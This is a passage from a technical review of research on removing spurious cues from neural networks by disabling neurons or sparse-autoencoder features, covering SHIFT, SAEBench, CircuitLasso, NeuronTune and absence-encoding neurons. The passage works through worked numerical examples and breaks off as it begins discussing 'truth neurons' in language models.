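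They instead gave neurons an advantage by using information that SHIFT did not have. They used the balanced biographies, with their gender labels, to find the 55 neurons that contributed most to gender accuracy, and mean-ablated them (the neuron row in the table). This raised profession accuracy to only 75.5%, compared with 88.5% for removing the features that people had chosen by reading examples.

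This is the most direct evidence that features are the better unit, but it compares removing equal numbers of each. Gender accuracy was still 73.2% after the 55 neurons were removed, which means much of the gender signal remained. If a network spreads gender over many neurons, 55 may be too few. Removing 200 might have worked better, or it might have destroyed what the classifier needed to recognise professions. Testing a range of numbers would help show which. The results also do not include a classifier retrained after neurons were removed, although retraining helped considerably with features.

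The neurons were also chosen for their effect on gender accuracy rather than for raising profession accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou's approach would have measured profession accuracy directly and might have found a better set.

When the researchers used gender labels to choose 55 features, profession accuracy was again 88.5%, so people who judged the features by reading examples did as well as a selection based on the labels. Marks and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 62.9% for the label-based selection, lower than SHIFT's 76.0%, but that figure does not fit their other results. The label-based selection's profession and gender accuracies imply an average of 84.2% on female professors and male nurses. If one of these groups had scored 62.9%, the other would have needed more than 100%. The same problem arises for the groups that fitted the training pattern, which averaged 92.8%.

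Gender is also an easy cue for a person to recognise. Pronouns and first names stand out in the examples that activate a feature, and they clearly should not determine someone's profession. If a medical classifier relied on a subtle difference between two hospitals' writing styles, a person reviewing its features might well mistake the relevant ones for harmless ones.

### Turning the experiment into a score

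Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, adapted SHIFT into a test of autoencoders. They trained more than 200 of them, in seven designs, and applied eight measures to each. One is spurious correlation removal, which follows the biography experiment but replaces the human judge with a calculation. A separate classifier learns to predict the misleading cue, and the test removes the features that contribute most to that classifier's answers. If $A_{base}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on the intended task, $A_{abl}$ its accuracy after the removal, and $A_{oracle}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept, the score is

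$$S = \frac{A_{abl} - A_{base}}{A_{oracle} - A_{base}}$$

A score of 0 means the removal brought no improvement, and 1 means it repaired all the damage from the biased training data. Using the figures from the biography experiment, the features chosen in SHIFT would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86, and the 55 neurons would score 0.44.

Besides professors and nurses, the test covers pairs such as surgeons and psychologists, and product reviews in which the product category is correlated with whether the reviewer liked the product. The features are chosen using labels for the misleading cue. A high score therefore shows that an autoencoder has separated the two concepts, but not that a person without those labels would find the right features.

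Karvonen and colleagues tested how well the designs separated concepts in Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights. They mostly compared the effect of removing 20 features, few enough for a person to inspect. Matryoshka autoencoders scored best. They learn nested sets of features, in which a small set has to reconstruct the activations by itself and larger sets add detail. The original sparse autoencoder design scored worst. Matryoshka autoencoders were slightly worse at reconstructing activations, which is the quality most developers try to improve. Someone who chooses an autoencoder by its reconstruction error could therefore pick one that is less useful for removing concepts. The nested design showed no advantage in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and similar concepts less clearly.

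Increasing the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000 made individual features easier to interpret but lowered the removal scores of most designs. One likely reason is feature splitting, in which a single broad feature becomes several narrow ones. A gender feature might split into separate features for pronouns, women's names and words such as "wife", so removing 20 features would take away less of the concept. The scores of publicly available autoencoders for two Gemma models, with up to a million features, showed the same trend.

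Another problem is feature absorption. Suppose an autoencoder could learn one feature for "mammal" and another for "pig". A text about pigs would activate both, which the training penalty discourages. The autoencoder can lower the penalty by storing the information that a pig is a mammal in the pig feature and leaving the mammal feature inactive on pigs. Someone who saw the mammal feature respond to dogs, horses and whales would reasonably conclude that it stood for mammals, but removing it would leave the model's information about pigs intact. Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar gap in spelling, where a feature for words that begin with S may respond to 95% of them and miss the rest for no apparent reason.

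A feature that looks meaningful is also weak evidence, by itself, of what the model has learned. In an appendix, Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained language model with random weights. When another language model judged how well descriptions of the features predicted their activity, these features scored only slightly lower than those from the trained model. The removal test distinguished the two sets much more clearly. Intervening on features is therefore a better check than judging whether they are readable, as it is for neurons.

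### Larger models and simpler methods

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on a very small model. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the biography task on two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They also introduced CircuitLasso, a faster way to find the features that matter.

CircuitLasso uses a standard statistical method, the lasso, to predict the profession from the autoencoder features $\mathbf{Z}$ of a single layer. It looks for weights $A$ that minimise

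$$\mathcal{L}_{pred}(y, A^\top \mathbf{Z}) + \lambda \|A\|_1$$

The first term measures the errors in predicting the professions $y$. The second penalises large weights, so most features end up with a weight close to zero. A person inspects the features with the largest weights and sets the ones related to gender to zero. Unlike SHIFT, the method does not need to calculate gradients through the language model, and it found its features between 7 and 8.5 times faster. On the largest model it took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT. Neither time includes a person reading between 41 and 71 features, which probably takes much longer.

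SHIFT removes features inside the language model and applies the original classifier to what remains. CircuitLasso instead trains a new classifier with the features as inputs, then deletes some of those inputs. CircuitLasso's results therefore show that gender can be removed from a classifier built on features, but not that the original classifier has been repaired.

Yin and colleagues compared both methods with two others. Concept bottleneck probing measures how similar a biography's activations are to those for 20 words, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a classifier on these similarities alone. Sparse probing trains a classifier on a small number of autoencoder features. Each cell below gives profession accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

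| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% / 24.4% | 69.6% / 4.1% | 70.8% / 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% / 76.0% | 72.8% / 43.7% | 77.1% / 67.9% |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5% / 75.8% | 77.5% / 50.5% | 81.5% / 69.8% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% / 67.7% | 90.1% / 86.8% | 94.7% / 91.5% |
| Sparse probing | 84.0% / 70.0% | 90.5% / 87.5% | 95.0% / 91.0% |
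| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1% / 89.0% | 94.2% / 92.4% | 96.0% / 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2% / 88.7% | 95.1% / 92.9% | 96.9% / 91.5% |

On the Gemma models, removing features without retraining worked poorly. SHIFT raised profession accuracy by only 3.2 points on the smaller model and 6.3 on the larger one, and a classifier that used 20 keywords did far better on both. Gender accuracy fell to about 52% on both models, so the removal did get rid of gender. Retraining brought profession accuracy to 94% and 96% respectively, so the information about professions was still there. The original classifier had apparently relied so heavily on gender that it had little else to use once gender was removed.

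This weakens the case for disabling alone as a repair. In the larger models, most of the improvement came from retraining on activations that no longer carried the cue. It is also fairer to compare the two probing methods with retrained classifiers, since both methods train a classifier too. On Gemma-2-9B, retrained SHIFT was 1.3 points more accurate than the keyword method overall and 1.2 points less accurate on the worst group. The keyword method needs no autoencoder, but someone has to choose words that describe the professions.

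Differences of a point or two between the remaining methods are hard to interpret. A classifier trained on balanced data should be close to the highest achievable accuracy, but CircuitLasso with retraining exceeded the 95.7% that this classifier reached on Gemma-2-9B. For Pythia-70M, the SHIFT accuracies are identical to those published by Marks and colleagues, so they may not come from a new run. Yin and colleagues claim that their method is faster and treat the small gains in accuracy as a side benefit. They did not test neurons on this task, so their results do not show whether features are a better unit than neurons.

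CircuitLasso also links features because they occur together, without testing what happens when one of them changes. In a study of how GPT-2 judges grammar, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later feature for words such as "himself". Yin and colleagues consider this link spurious and attribute it to sentences in which both features occur. Someone who trusted such links could remove a feature that only accompanies the cue.

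### Disabling part of a neuron's range

If the trouble is that one neuron carries several concepts, it may be possible to separate them without an autoencoder. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* proposes a method called NeuronLens, which switches a neuron off only when its activation is in the range typical of the concept to be removed. The range comes from labelled examples. If $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation on texts about the concept and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, the method sets the activation to zero whenever it lies between

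$$\mu - 2.5\sigma \quad \text{and} \quad \mu + 2.5\sigma$$

For a bell-shaped distribution, a range of 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean covers 98.76% of the concept's activations. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on sports news and −1 on business news, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for both. The sports range is then 1 to 3, and the business range is −2 to 0. Removing activations in the sports range leaves nearly all business articles unaffected. If the business average were 1.5, the ranges would mostly overlap, and the method would harm performance on business news about as much as disabling the whole neuron.

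In a GPT-2 model that sorts news articles into four topics, one neuron's activation ranges for the topics were partly separate, while another's overlapped completely.

The goal of the experiments was to make models fail on one class of text while still recognising the others. The interventions targeted the 50% of neurons in one layer of GPT-2 that were most active for the target class, and 30% in Llama-3.2-3B, a newer and larger model. The table shows the models' loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over target classes after excluding extreme values.

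| Model and task | Target class: whole neurons | Target class: ranges | Other classes: whole neurons | Other classes: ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 4 news topics | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, 14 encyclopedia topics | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, 4 news topics | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, 14 encyclopedia topics | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Restricting the intervention to a range removed the target class almost as thoroughly, and the other classes dropped 9 to 25 points less. The removal was fairly precise in GPT-2 on the encyclopedia task, but in Llama even the range-based method destroyed much of the model's ability to recognise the other topics. This is perhaps not surprising, since zeroing parts of 30% of a layer's neurons is a very large intervention.

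Some failures also don't show in the averages. When the target was the last of the four news topics, GPT-2 lost 8.0 points on the other topics with ranges and only 2.4 with whole neurons. Across all four targets, the probability the model gave to the correct answer on the other topics fell further with ranges (22.3 points) than with whole neurons (16.3), although accuracy fell less. One possible reason is that zero is not necessarily neutral. In the invented neuron above, zero lies at the edge of the range for business news, so setting the neuron to zero on a sports article could make the article look slightly more like business news.

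NeuronLens needs labelled examples of the concept but no second network, so it takes much less compute than training an autoencoder. Its published comparison is with disabling whole neurons. A test against autoencoder features, on the same model and with the same amount of damage to the target, would show whether the extra compute makes removal more precise.

### Training the model so that a concept can be removed

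Researchers can also avoid searching the finished model for the right unit. CBM-HNMU, a method for image classifiers presented at ICCV in 2025, first builds an interpretable copy whose answers depend on named concepts. It removes the concepts that make the copy's answers worse, then trains the original classifier to reproduce the corrected copy's outputs, a process called distillation. The best reported gain in accuracy was 2.64%.

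This approach avoids having to find which of the original's neurons hold a detrimental concept, because it removes the concept from a copy in which every concept has its own place. But distillation, like Guan and colleagues' retraining, can change weights throughout the network, so some of the gain may come from the additional training. A fair control would repeat the distillation without removing any concepts from the copy.

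In sparse concept anchoring, published in December 2025, developers choose a concept and train the network from the start to represent it in a dimension fixed in advance. They can later remove the concept by deleting that dimension. If a biography classifier had been trained to keep gender in one such dimension, nobody would have needed to read through 67 features to find it.

However, developers must know before training which concept someone will want to remove. In the biography experiment, the researchers could have guessed that gender would cause trouble, but SHIFT is meant for cues nobody anticipated and for models that have already been trained.

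## Why removing a neuron can raise accuracy

Guan and colleagues reported a gain of about 1.3% from disabling neurons whose concepts did not fit the scene, but they described testing these removals only on images the network had misclassified. A network with two neurons can show how such a gain can arise and why it may disappear when the test includes every image.

### One removal, two photographs

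Suppose a network chooses between "bedroom" and "utility room". Its bed neuron has a weight of 1.0 for bedroom and 0 for utility room, and its appliance neuron has a weight of −0.2 for bedroom and 0.8 for utility room. A photograph of a bedroom with a refrigerator gives the bed neuron an activation of 2 and the appliance neuron an activation of 3. Bedroom scores 2 × 1.0 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.4 and utility room scores 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, so the network wrongly chooses utility room. With the appliance neuron disabled, bedroom scores 2.0 and utility room scores 0, so the network correctly chooses bedroom.

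Now take a photograph of a utility room in which a pile of sheets slightly activates the bed neuron, so that the activations are 0.5 and 3. The same removal turns a right answer into a wrong one:

| Appliance neuron | Bedroom photograph: bedroom / utility room | Utility-room photograph: bedroom / utility room |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 1.4 / 2.4 (wrong) | −0.1 / 2.4 (right) |
| Fixed at 0 | 2.0 / 0 (right) | 0.5 / 0 (wrong) |
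| Fixed at an average of 1.5 | 1.7 / 1.2 (right) | 0.2 / 1.2 (right) |

With these weights, the bedroom score minus the utility-room score equals the bed neuron's activation minus the appliance neuron's, so the intact network answers "bedroom" when the bed neuron is the more active one. After zero ablation, it answers "bedroom" whenever the bed neuron is active. After mean ablation, it answers "bedroom" only when the bed neuron's activation exceeds 1.5, a threshold that happens to give the right answer for both photographs.

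Zero ablation raises accuracy here only if the test contains more photographs like the first than like the second. A concept label would mark the appliance neuron as a poor fit for bedrooms, and the neuron is harmful on the first photograph. But the label doesn't show how many utility rooms the network will misclassify without the neuron, and whether overall accuracy rises depends on that number.

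### Why training keeps a harmful neuron

If the network does better without a neuron, it is odd that training kept it. Disabling a neuron in the last convolutional layer of a network like ResNet-18 has the same effect as setting all its weights for the class scores to zero, which training could have done. So if training has minimized the average loss on the training images, removing such a neuron cannot lower it further.

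Removing a neuron can still raise accuracy. Loss and accuracy are different measures, and a removal can correct a few answers that were narrowly wrong while making others less confident. The network may also have fitted chance details of its training images. The best-studied reason is that the test images contain a different mix from the training images, so a good cue in training becomes a bad one in testing.

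Waterbirds, a standard benchmark for this problem, consists of birds that researchers pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The background is a spurious feature, since it goes with the class in training but does not define it:

| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,225 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 |

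A network that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images and 50% of the test images. It would misclassify every landbird on water and every waterbird on land, so its worst-group accuracy would be 0%. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) calls the largest groups in the training set majority groups and the rest minority groups. The worst group is usually a minority group.

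The same neuron can raise accuracy on the training set and lower it on the test set. For example, disabling a neuron that responds to land and favours "landbird" might correct 30 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land and introduce errors on 100 of the 3,498 images of landbirds on land. That would be a net loss of 70 correct answers, or 1.5 points. If the same proportions held on the test set, disabling the neuron would correct 344 answers and introduce 64 errors, a gain of 4.9 points.

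Repairing the gender classifier and removing gender features in SHIFT both fit this description. In each case, researchers measured the gain on a dataset with a different mix of people from the training data.

### A simple model of the shortcut

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, use a simple mathematical model to show why training prefers a shortcut. Each example has a core component $\mathbf{x}_{core}$, such as the bird's feathers, and a spurious component $\mathbf{x}_{spu}$, such as the background. The label $y$ and the spurious component follow

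$$y = \boldsymbol\beta^T \mathbf{x}_{core} + \varepsilon_{core}, \qquad \mathbf{x}_{spu} = (2a-1)\,\boldsymbol\gamma\, y + \boldsymbol\varepsilon_{spu}$$

Here $\boldsymbol\beta$ and $\boldsymbol\gamma$ are fixed unit vectors, and the $\varepsilon$ terms are noise. The variable $a$ is 1 with probability $p$, in which case the background matches the label. Otherwise $a$ is 0, and the background points to the opposite label. The core component is much noisier than the spurious one, so the background is the more precise cue whenever it matches.

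For a linear network trained on such data, Zheng and colleagues derive a weight of $z$ on the spurious component and $1 - z$ on the core component, where

$$z = \frac{(2p-1)\,\eta_{core}^2}{\eta_{core}^2 + \eta_{spu}^2}$$

and $\eta^2$ is the variance of each kind of noise. With $p$ at 0.95 and variances of 1 and 0.1, the spurious weight is 0.82 and the core weight is 0.18. When the background matches, the two components add up to 1. When it does not, they give 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64, which is the wrong sign, so the network usually gets these examples wrong.

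The derivation minimises a lower bound on the loss instead of the loss itself, so the formula is exact only when $p$ is 0.5 or 1. If the core signal has a variance of 1, the weights that minimise the loss in this example are about 0.70 and 0.37. The network still relies mainly on the shortcut and still tends to be wrong when the background does not match.

### Finding neurons from the network's mistakes

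Someone who knew the background of every image could look directly for neurons that track it. Zheng and colleagues want to find them without this information, so they use the network's mistakes. For neuron $i$ and class $y$, they take the median activation on misclassified images of the class and subtract the median on correctly classified ones:

$$\delta_i^y = \text{Med}(\bar{\mathcal V}_i^y) - \text{Med}(\hat{\mathcal V}_i^y)$$

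If a neuron's activations are 2, 3 and 7 on three misclassified waterbirds and 0, 1 and 4 on three correctly classified ones, its score is the difference between the medians, 3 − 1 = 2. A positive score marks the neuron as biased.

The score works because most mistakes come from examples whose background does not match their class. Zheng and colleagues prove this within their linear model, assuming that $p$ exceeds 3/4, that the spurious component has much less noise than the core one, and that the network rarely errs when the background matches. A biased neuron is then one that is more active on examples of the class whose background does not match. For waterbirds, this would be a neuron that responds to land.

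The method, also called NeuronTune, sets the biased neurons to zero and retrains only the network's last layer, with equal numbers of images from each class. A neuron with a positive score for any class is set to zero for all of them. Zheng and colleagues argue that, in a well-defined task, a neuron biased for one class cannot be a core contributor to another. The appliance neuron above is a counterexample. It is more active on misclassified bedrooms than on correctly classified ones, so NeuronTune would disable it, yet the network needs it to recognise utility rooms. The problem should grow with the number of classes. Their experiments have two to nine classes, but in a network with 365 kinds of scene, almost every neuron might have a positive score for at least one.

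Their last theorem states that retraining this way brings the network closer to an unbiased one, assuming every neuron responds about equally to the core and spurious components. Retraining then leaves the spurious weight at $z$ and raises the core weight from $1 - z$ to about $z$. In the example above, both weights would be 0.82. They would cancel when the background does not match, so the network would be guessing on the minority groups. Guessing is better than usually being wrong, but it is well below the accuracy the method reaches in practice.

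The assumption also conflicts with the starting point, because if it held exactly, the core and spurious weights would already be equal in the original network. Since they add up to 1, both would be 0.5, and retraining would bring no improvement. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

### How much of the gain comes from the neurons

Zheng and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and three other collections. In CelebA, the network has to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the spurious feature. In MultiNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, and words such as "nobody" are the spurious feature. In CivilComments, it detects toxic comments, and mentions of groups such as religions are the spurious feature. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

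| Collection | Original network | Last layer retrained | Retrained with neurons suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 53.9% | 83.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 63.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 81.5% | 82.4% |

The third column comes from a control that retrained on class-balanced data with every neuron working. Retraining accounts for about half of the improvement on Waterbirds and nearly all of it on CivilComments, while suppression matters much more on CelebA and MultiNLI. So suppressing the chosen neurons helped on top of retraining. Zheng and colleagues did not test suppression without retraining, so these results don't show whether disabling the neurons would have helped by itself. They also did not test retraining with random neurons suppressed.

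They tried partially suppressing the neurons on CelebA, in a version that used half the held-out images to find the neurons and the other half to retrain. Worst-group accuracy was 73.0% with the neurons intact, 71.5% with their activations multiplied by 0.2, and 87.3% with their activations multiplied by 0. This is what one would expect if retraining undoes anything short of full removal, since a weight five times as large exactly compensates for an activation one fifth the size. Zeroing a neuron helped because the last layer then had to learn to classify the images without it.

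The choice of images used to find the neurons also mattered. When Zheng and colleagues chose neurons using the training images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 78.0%, below the 82.7% from retraining alone. They suggest that networks may have memorised patterns in those images. Another reason may be that the held-out Waterbirds images show each type of bird equally often on land and on water. The method does not use background labels, but it benefits from images that someone has already balanced.

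Retraining can give similar results without removing any neurons. DFR, which retrains the last layer on held-out images using group labels, reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.4% on Waterbirds and 87.0% on CelebA. The version of NeuronTune that used the same held-out images reached 92.5% and 87.3%. The smallest test group in CelebA is 180 blond men, so if they are the worst group, the 0.3-point difference amounts to about half an image. NeuronTune has the advantage of needing no group labels. The method in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) also avoids them, by estimating which training images belong to minority groups and giving those images more weight. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, while the majority groups lost one or two points, though this result comes from a single run.

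NeuronTune lowered average accuracy on all four of these collections, by between 1.3 and 3.6 points. On Waterbirds it fell from 97.3% to 94.4%. This average presumably weights each group by its size in the training set, where the minority groups make up only 5% of the images. It cannot be the plain share of correct test images, because the network that scored 97.3% had a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%. It therefore got at least 176 of the 5,734 test images wrong, which limits the plain share to 96.9%. With the presumed weighting, the reported loss mainly reflects the majority groups, and a plain count of correct test images might have shown a gain.

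### A few channels and the minority groups

In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) disabled neurons in a trained network without retraining it. They used ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and treated each channel, the equivalent of a filter, as a neuron. For each group of images, they computed how sensitive the loss was to small changes in each channel's weights, set the one to three most sensitive channels to zero, and measured the change in accuracy. They repeated this with the channels that had the largest weights.

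Training accuracy changed by up to 11.96 points in a minority group and 2.15 points in a majority group, and it mostly fell in the minority groups. You and colleagues conclude that the network relies on a few neurons to memorise minority examples, whereas knowledge about the majority groups is spread throughout the network. When they removed the channels with the largest weights, training accuracy in the minority groups changed by up to 10.72 points but test accuracy by no more than 2.48. This supports their view that the channels help with particular training images, but removing them had little effect on accuracy for new ones.

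The groups differ less when the changes are counted in images. A change of 11.96 points is 22 of the 184 landbirds on water, while 2.15 points in either majority group is at least 23 images. The minority groups may also be easier to disturb. The network correctly classified only 48% of the landbirds on water and 70% of the waterbirds on land, compared with more than 97% in the majority groups. Many minority images probably lie close to the boundary between the two answers, where any small disturbance can change the result. Disabling random channels would help separate this effect from memorisation.

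You and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on new images from 64.0% to 80.9% by fine-tuning a network that kept all its channels. They made a copy of the network without the most prominent 0.01% of its channels, then trained the full network to produce internal features similar to the copy's. The gain also depended on the loss used in fine-tuning. Replacing its squared-error term with cross-entropy cut the gain from 16.9 points to 7.3. This is evidence that a network can learn to depend less on a few channels, not that removing them improves it.

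### A gain without retraining

The clearest case of improvement from disabling alone comes from music. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* describes an audio network with 36,864 neurons, in which the researchers looked for neurons that respond to only a few of ten genres. For each neuron, they calculated how often it was active on each genre and turned these rates into shares $\tilde P_c$ that add up to 1. They then computed the entropy of the shares:

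$$-\sum_c \tilde P_c \log \tilde P_c$$

A neuron that is equally active on all ten genres has an entropy of 2.30, the highest possible value. One that is active on 80% of classical clips, 80% of jazz clips and 5% of clips in each other genre has an entropy of 1.47. The researchers took the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and kept those most often active on a genre.

Classical and jazz shared 26 such neurons. The network already classified every classical and jazz clip correctly. Setting the 26 neurons to zero improved its accuracy on country and pop, while disabling 26 random neurons changed nothing. The researchers suggest that the network had misclassified some clips because it relied too much on these neurons.

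This resembles the invented appliance neuron, which supports one class and causes mistakes on another. The researchers chose the neurons by what they respond to. A neuron for classical music and jazz does not fit country or pop, so sorting by concept would have found it. But it does not fit the other six genres either, and the researchers report an improvement only for country and pop. They could use the labels to find neurons whose removal could help, but not to tell which genres would benefit. Bau and colleagues' church generator and the emotional speech experiment had more predictable results because they tested whether removing a neuron damages what it responds to, which is easier to predict than where the removal will correct mistakes.

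### Whether a list of core concepts would find spurious features

Zheng and colleagues inspected the three neurons with the highest scores for each Waterbirds class. The neurons for waterbirds responded mainly to land backgrounds, and those for landbirds responded mainly to water. For the CelebA images of people who were not blond, the three highest-scoring neurons responded most strongly to photographs of women. Someone labelling these neurons by concept would probably have marked them for removal too.

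However, the neurons the method keeps, which have the lowest scores for waterbirds, mostly responded to parts of birds and to water backgrounds. Water is just as spurious as land on this benchmark. A list of core concepts drawn from a knowledge graph would very likely include water for waterbirds, because people associate the two. Guan and colleagues' method would then classify the water neurons as positive. A spurious feature goes with a class without defining it. A knowledge graph records which things go together, so it is poorly suited to telling spurious features from core ones.

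For scenes, the difference between a spurious cue and a genuine one may not be clear. Lamps and curtains often appear in bedrooms without defining them. Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* that spuriousness is a matter of degree. A network that associates seagulls with the sea will make mistakes when a seagull appears on land, but the association helps it to recognise an indistinct bird over the sea. If most of the photographs it is given show seagulls by the sea, removing the cue could make it less accurate.

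Their method therefore weakens a cue by a chosen amount. They treat the spurious feature as a class, find the single connection that contributes most to recognising it, and change that connection's weight. The two photographs at the start of this section show why this can work better than disabling a whole neuron. If we reduce the appliance neuron's weight for utility room from 0.8 to 0.4, the bedroom photograph scores 1.4 for bedroom and 1.2 for utility room, and the utility-room photograph scores −0.1 for bedroom and 1.2 for utility room. The network now classifies both photographs correctly and can still use appliances as a cue.

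### Neurons that respond to what is missing

A label can also lead someone to remove a useful neuron when the neuron signals that something is absent. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define this precisely. Let $C$ be 1 if a concept is present in the input $x$ and 0 if it is not. A neuron $j$ encodes the absence of the concept if adding the concept lowers its activation $f_j$:

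$$f_j([x, C=1]) < f_j([x, C=0])$$

A network can build such a neuron by combining a negative weight from an earlier neuron that detects the concept with positive input that keeps the neuron active when the concept is missing. The positive input can come from another concept, from an average over the previous layer, or from a constant. Hesse and colleagues trained a small network to detect whether an image contained a green pixel. For its "no green pixel" output, the network learned to combine positive input from red and blue pixels with a negative weight for green.

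Ordinary labelling methods label a neuron by what is in the image when it is active, so they tend to find what activates the neuron and miss the concept that suppresses it. Attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an image contributes to a class score, have the same limitation. If the absence of refrigerators supports the answer "bedroom", the attribution for a typical bedroom cannot show this, because the picture contains no refrigerator.

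Hesse and colleagues therefore propose non-target attribution, which computes the contributions to one class's score on images of other classes. In a photograph of a kitchen, for example, the refrigerator's pixels would lower the bedroom score. They also search for the inputs that minimize a neuron's activation, measured before any step that sets negative values to zero.

To find out whether this happens in ordinary classifiers, they took the 100 images that most activated each neuron in a network's last feature layer and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. The table gives the average activations in two networks:

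| Patch | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| The kind that most activates the neuron | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| The kind that least activates the neuron | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The last kind of patch reduced activation by 68% in VGG-19 and 83% in ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues chose these patches because they produced low activations, but the patches also reduced activation when pasted into other photographs, while random patches had little effect. In several cases they inspected, a neuron responded to features of one dog breed and was suppressed by features of a similar breed. The same arrangement could help a scene classifier distinguish rooms that look alike.

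A "not" in Mu and Andreas's compositional labels does not identify these neurons. Compared with random patches on the same neurons, patches chosen from such labels lowered activation in VGG-19 only from 2.53 to 2.51. A label such as "water that is not blue" means the neuron's activation map seldom overlaps blue areas, which can be true even if adding something blue would not change its activation.

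### A useful neuron with a negative label

Suppose a neuron receives a positive input from a curtain detector and a negative one from a refrigerator detector, and outputs the difference, or zero if the difference is negative. It has a weight of 1 for "bedroom" and 0 for "kitchen". In a bedroom and a kitchen that both have curtains, the other neurons happen to give a total of 0.5 for bedroom and 1.5 for kitchen:

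| Photograph | Curtain detector | Refrigerator detector | Absence neuron | Bedroom / kitchen | Without the absence neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 / 1.5 (right) | 0.5 / 1.5 (wrong) |
| Kitchen | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 / 1.5 (right) | 0.5 / 1.5 (right) |

In bedrooms, the neuron's activation map would overlap the curtains. Guan and colleagues do not list curtains among the core concepts for bedrooms, so the neuron loses a point for every such photograph and is classified as negative. Someone who discovered its connection to refrigerators would also classify it as negative, since refrigerators do not belong in bedrooms. Yet disabling it makes the answer for the bedroom wrong and does not improve the answer for the kitchen.

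Disabling the refrigerator detector also does harm. With that detector fixed at zero, the absence neuron has an activation of 2 in the kitchen as well. The bedroom score there rises to 2.5, and the network misclassifies the kitchen as a bedroom. The absence neuron responds to the inserted zero as if there were no refrigerator, an example of the spoofing that Li and Janson describe.

Hesse and colleagues found a related problem when they tried to remove a bias from a classifier of skin lesions. In their training images, every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant one did. A common remedy adds a penalty during training whenever the patch contributes to the score for "benign". This discourages the network from treating the patch as a sign of a benign lesion, but it can still treat a missing patch as a sign of a malignant one. Hesse and colleagues used non-target attribution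 to penalise that as well:

| Training | Accuracy with no patches | Accuracy with patches only on malignant lesions | Malignant lesions with patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 51% | 2% | 0% |
| Penalty on presence | 77% | 41% | 17% |
| Penalty on presence and absence | 81% | 59% | 43% |

A network trained on images without patches also reached 81% on the first test. Penalising both routes clearly worked better than penalising one, but Hesse and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that their strategy removed the bias. Their best network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch and only 43% of those with one, so the patch still changed many answers.

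These results come from training with an extra penalty. Hesse and colleagues did not disable the neurons that encode absences, so it is unknown how often sorting by concept would mark a useful one for removal. Before disabling a neuron labelled negative for bedrooms, for example, researchers could add a refrigerator to photographs of bedrooms and see whether the neuron's activation falls. If it does, and the neuron normally raises the bedroom score, disabling it will lower that score in bedrooms without a refrigerator.

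## Whether disabling concept neurons controls models that generate text and images

The effect of disabling a neuron is harder to measure in a model that generates text or images than in a classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of answers, so researchers can count the ones that change. If a chatbot stops producing insults after someone disables ten of its neurons, the change may be limited to insults, or the chatbot may no longer be able to write a sentence.

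To count as control, disabling neurons should change the target behaviour as intended, leave other behaviour unchanged, and still work on inputs that were not used to choose the neurons. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026), a study of personality traits in language models, similarly requires its interventions to shift a trait in either direction, in a separate and varied set of situations, while the model still writes coherently and follows instructions.

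### Neurons for truth

Transformers combine attention, which moves information between words, with feed-forward blocks, which contain most of the neurons. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described these blocks as a memory that stores knowledge. Dai and colleagues then looked for "knowledge neurons" tied to single facts, and edited those facts by altering the neurons' activations. Later studies found that similar edits could also change linguistic features, so the idea that neurons store knowledge may be too simple. In *Truth Neurons* (2025), Li, Cao and colleagues review this history and ask whether some neurons favour true answers whatever the question is about.

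They used TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions about misconceptions, myths and similar traps. Each prompt gave one true and one false answer, labelled A and B in random order, and asked the model to pick one. For each neuron, they used integrated gradients to estimate its contribution to the probability of each letter, and took the difference:

$$D = \text{Attr}_{true} - \text{Attr}_{false}$$

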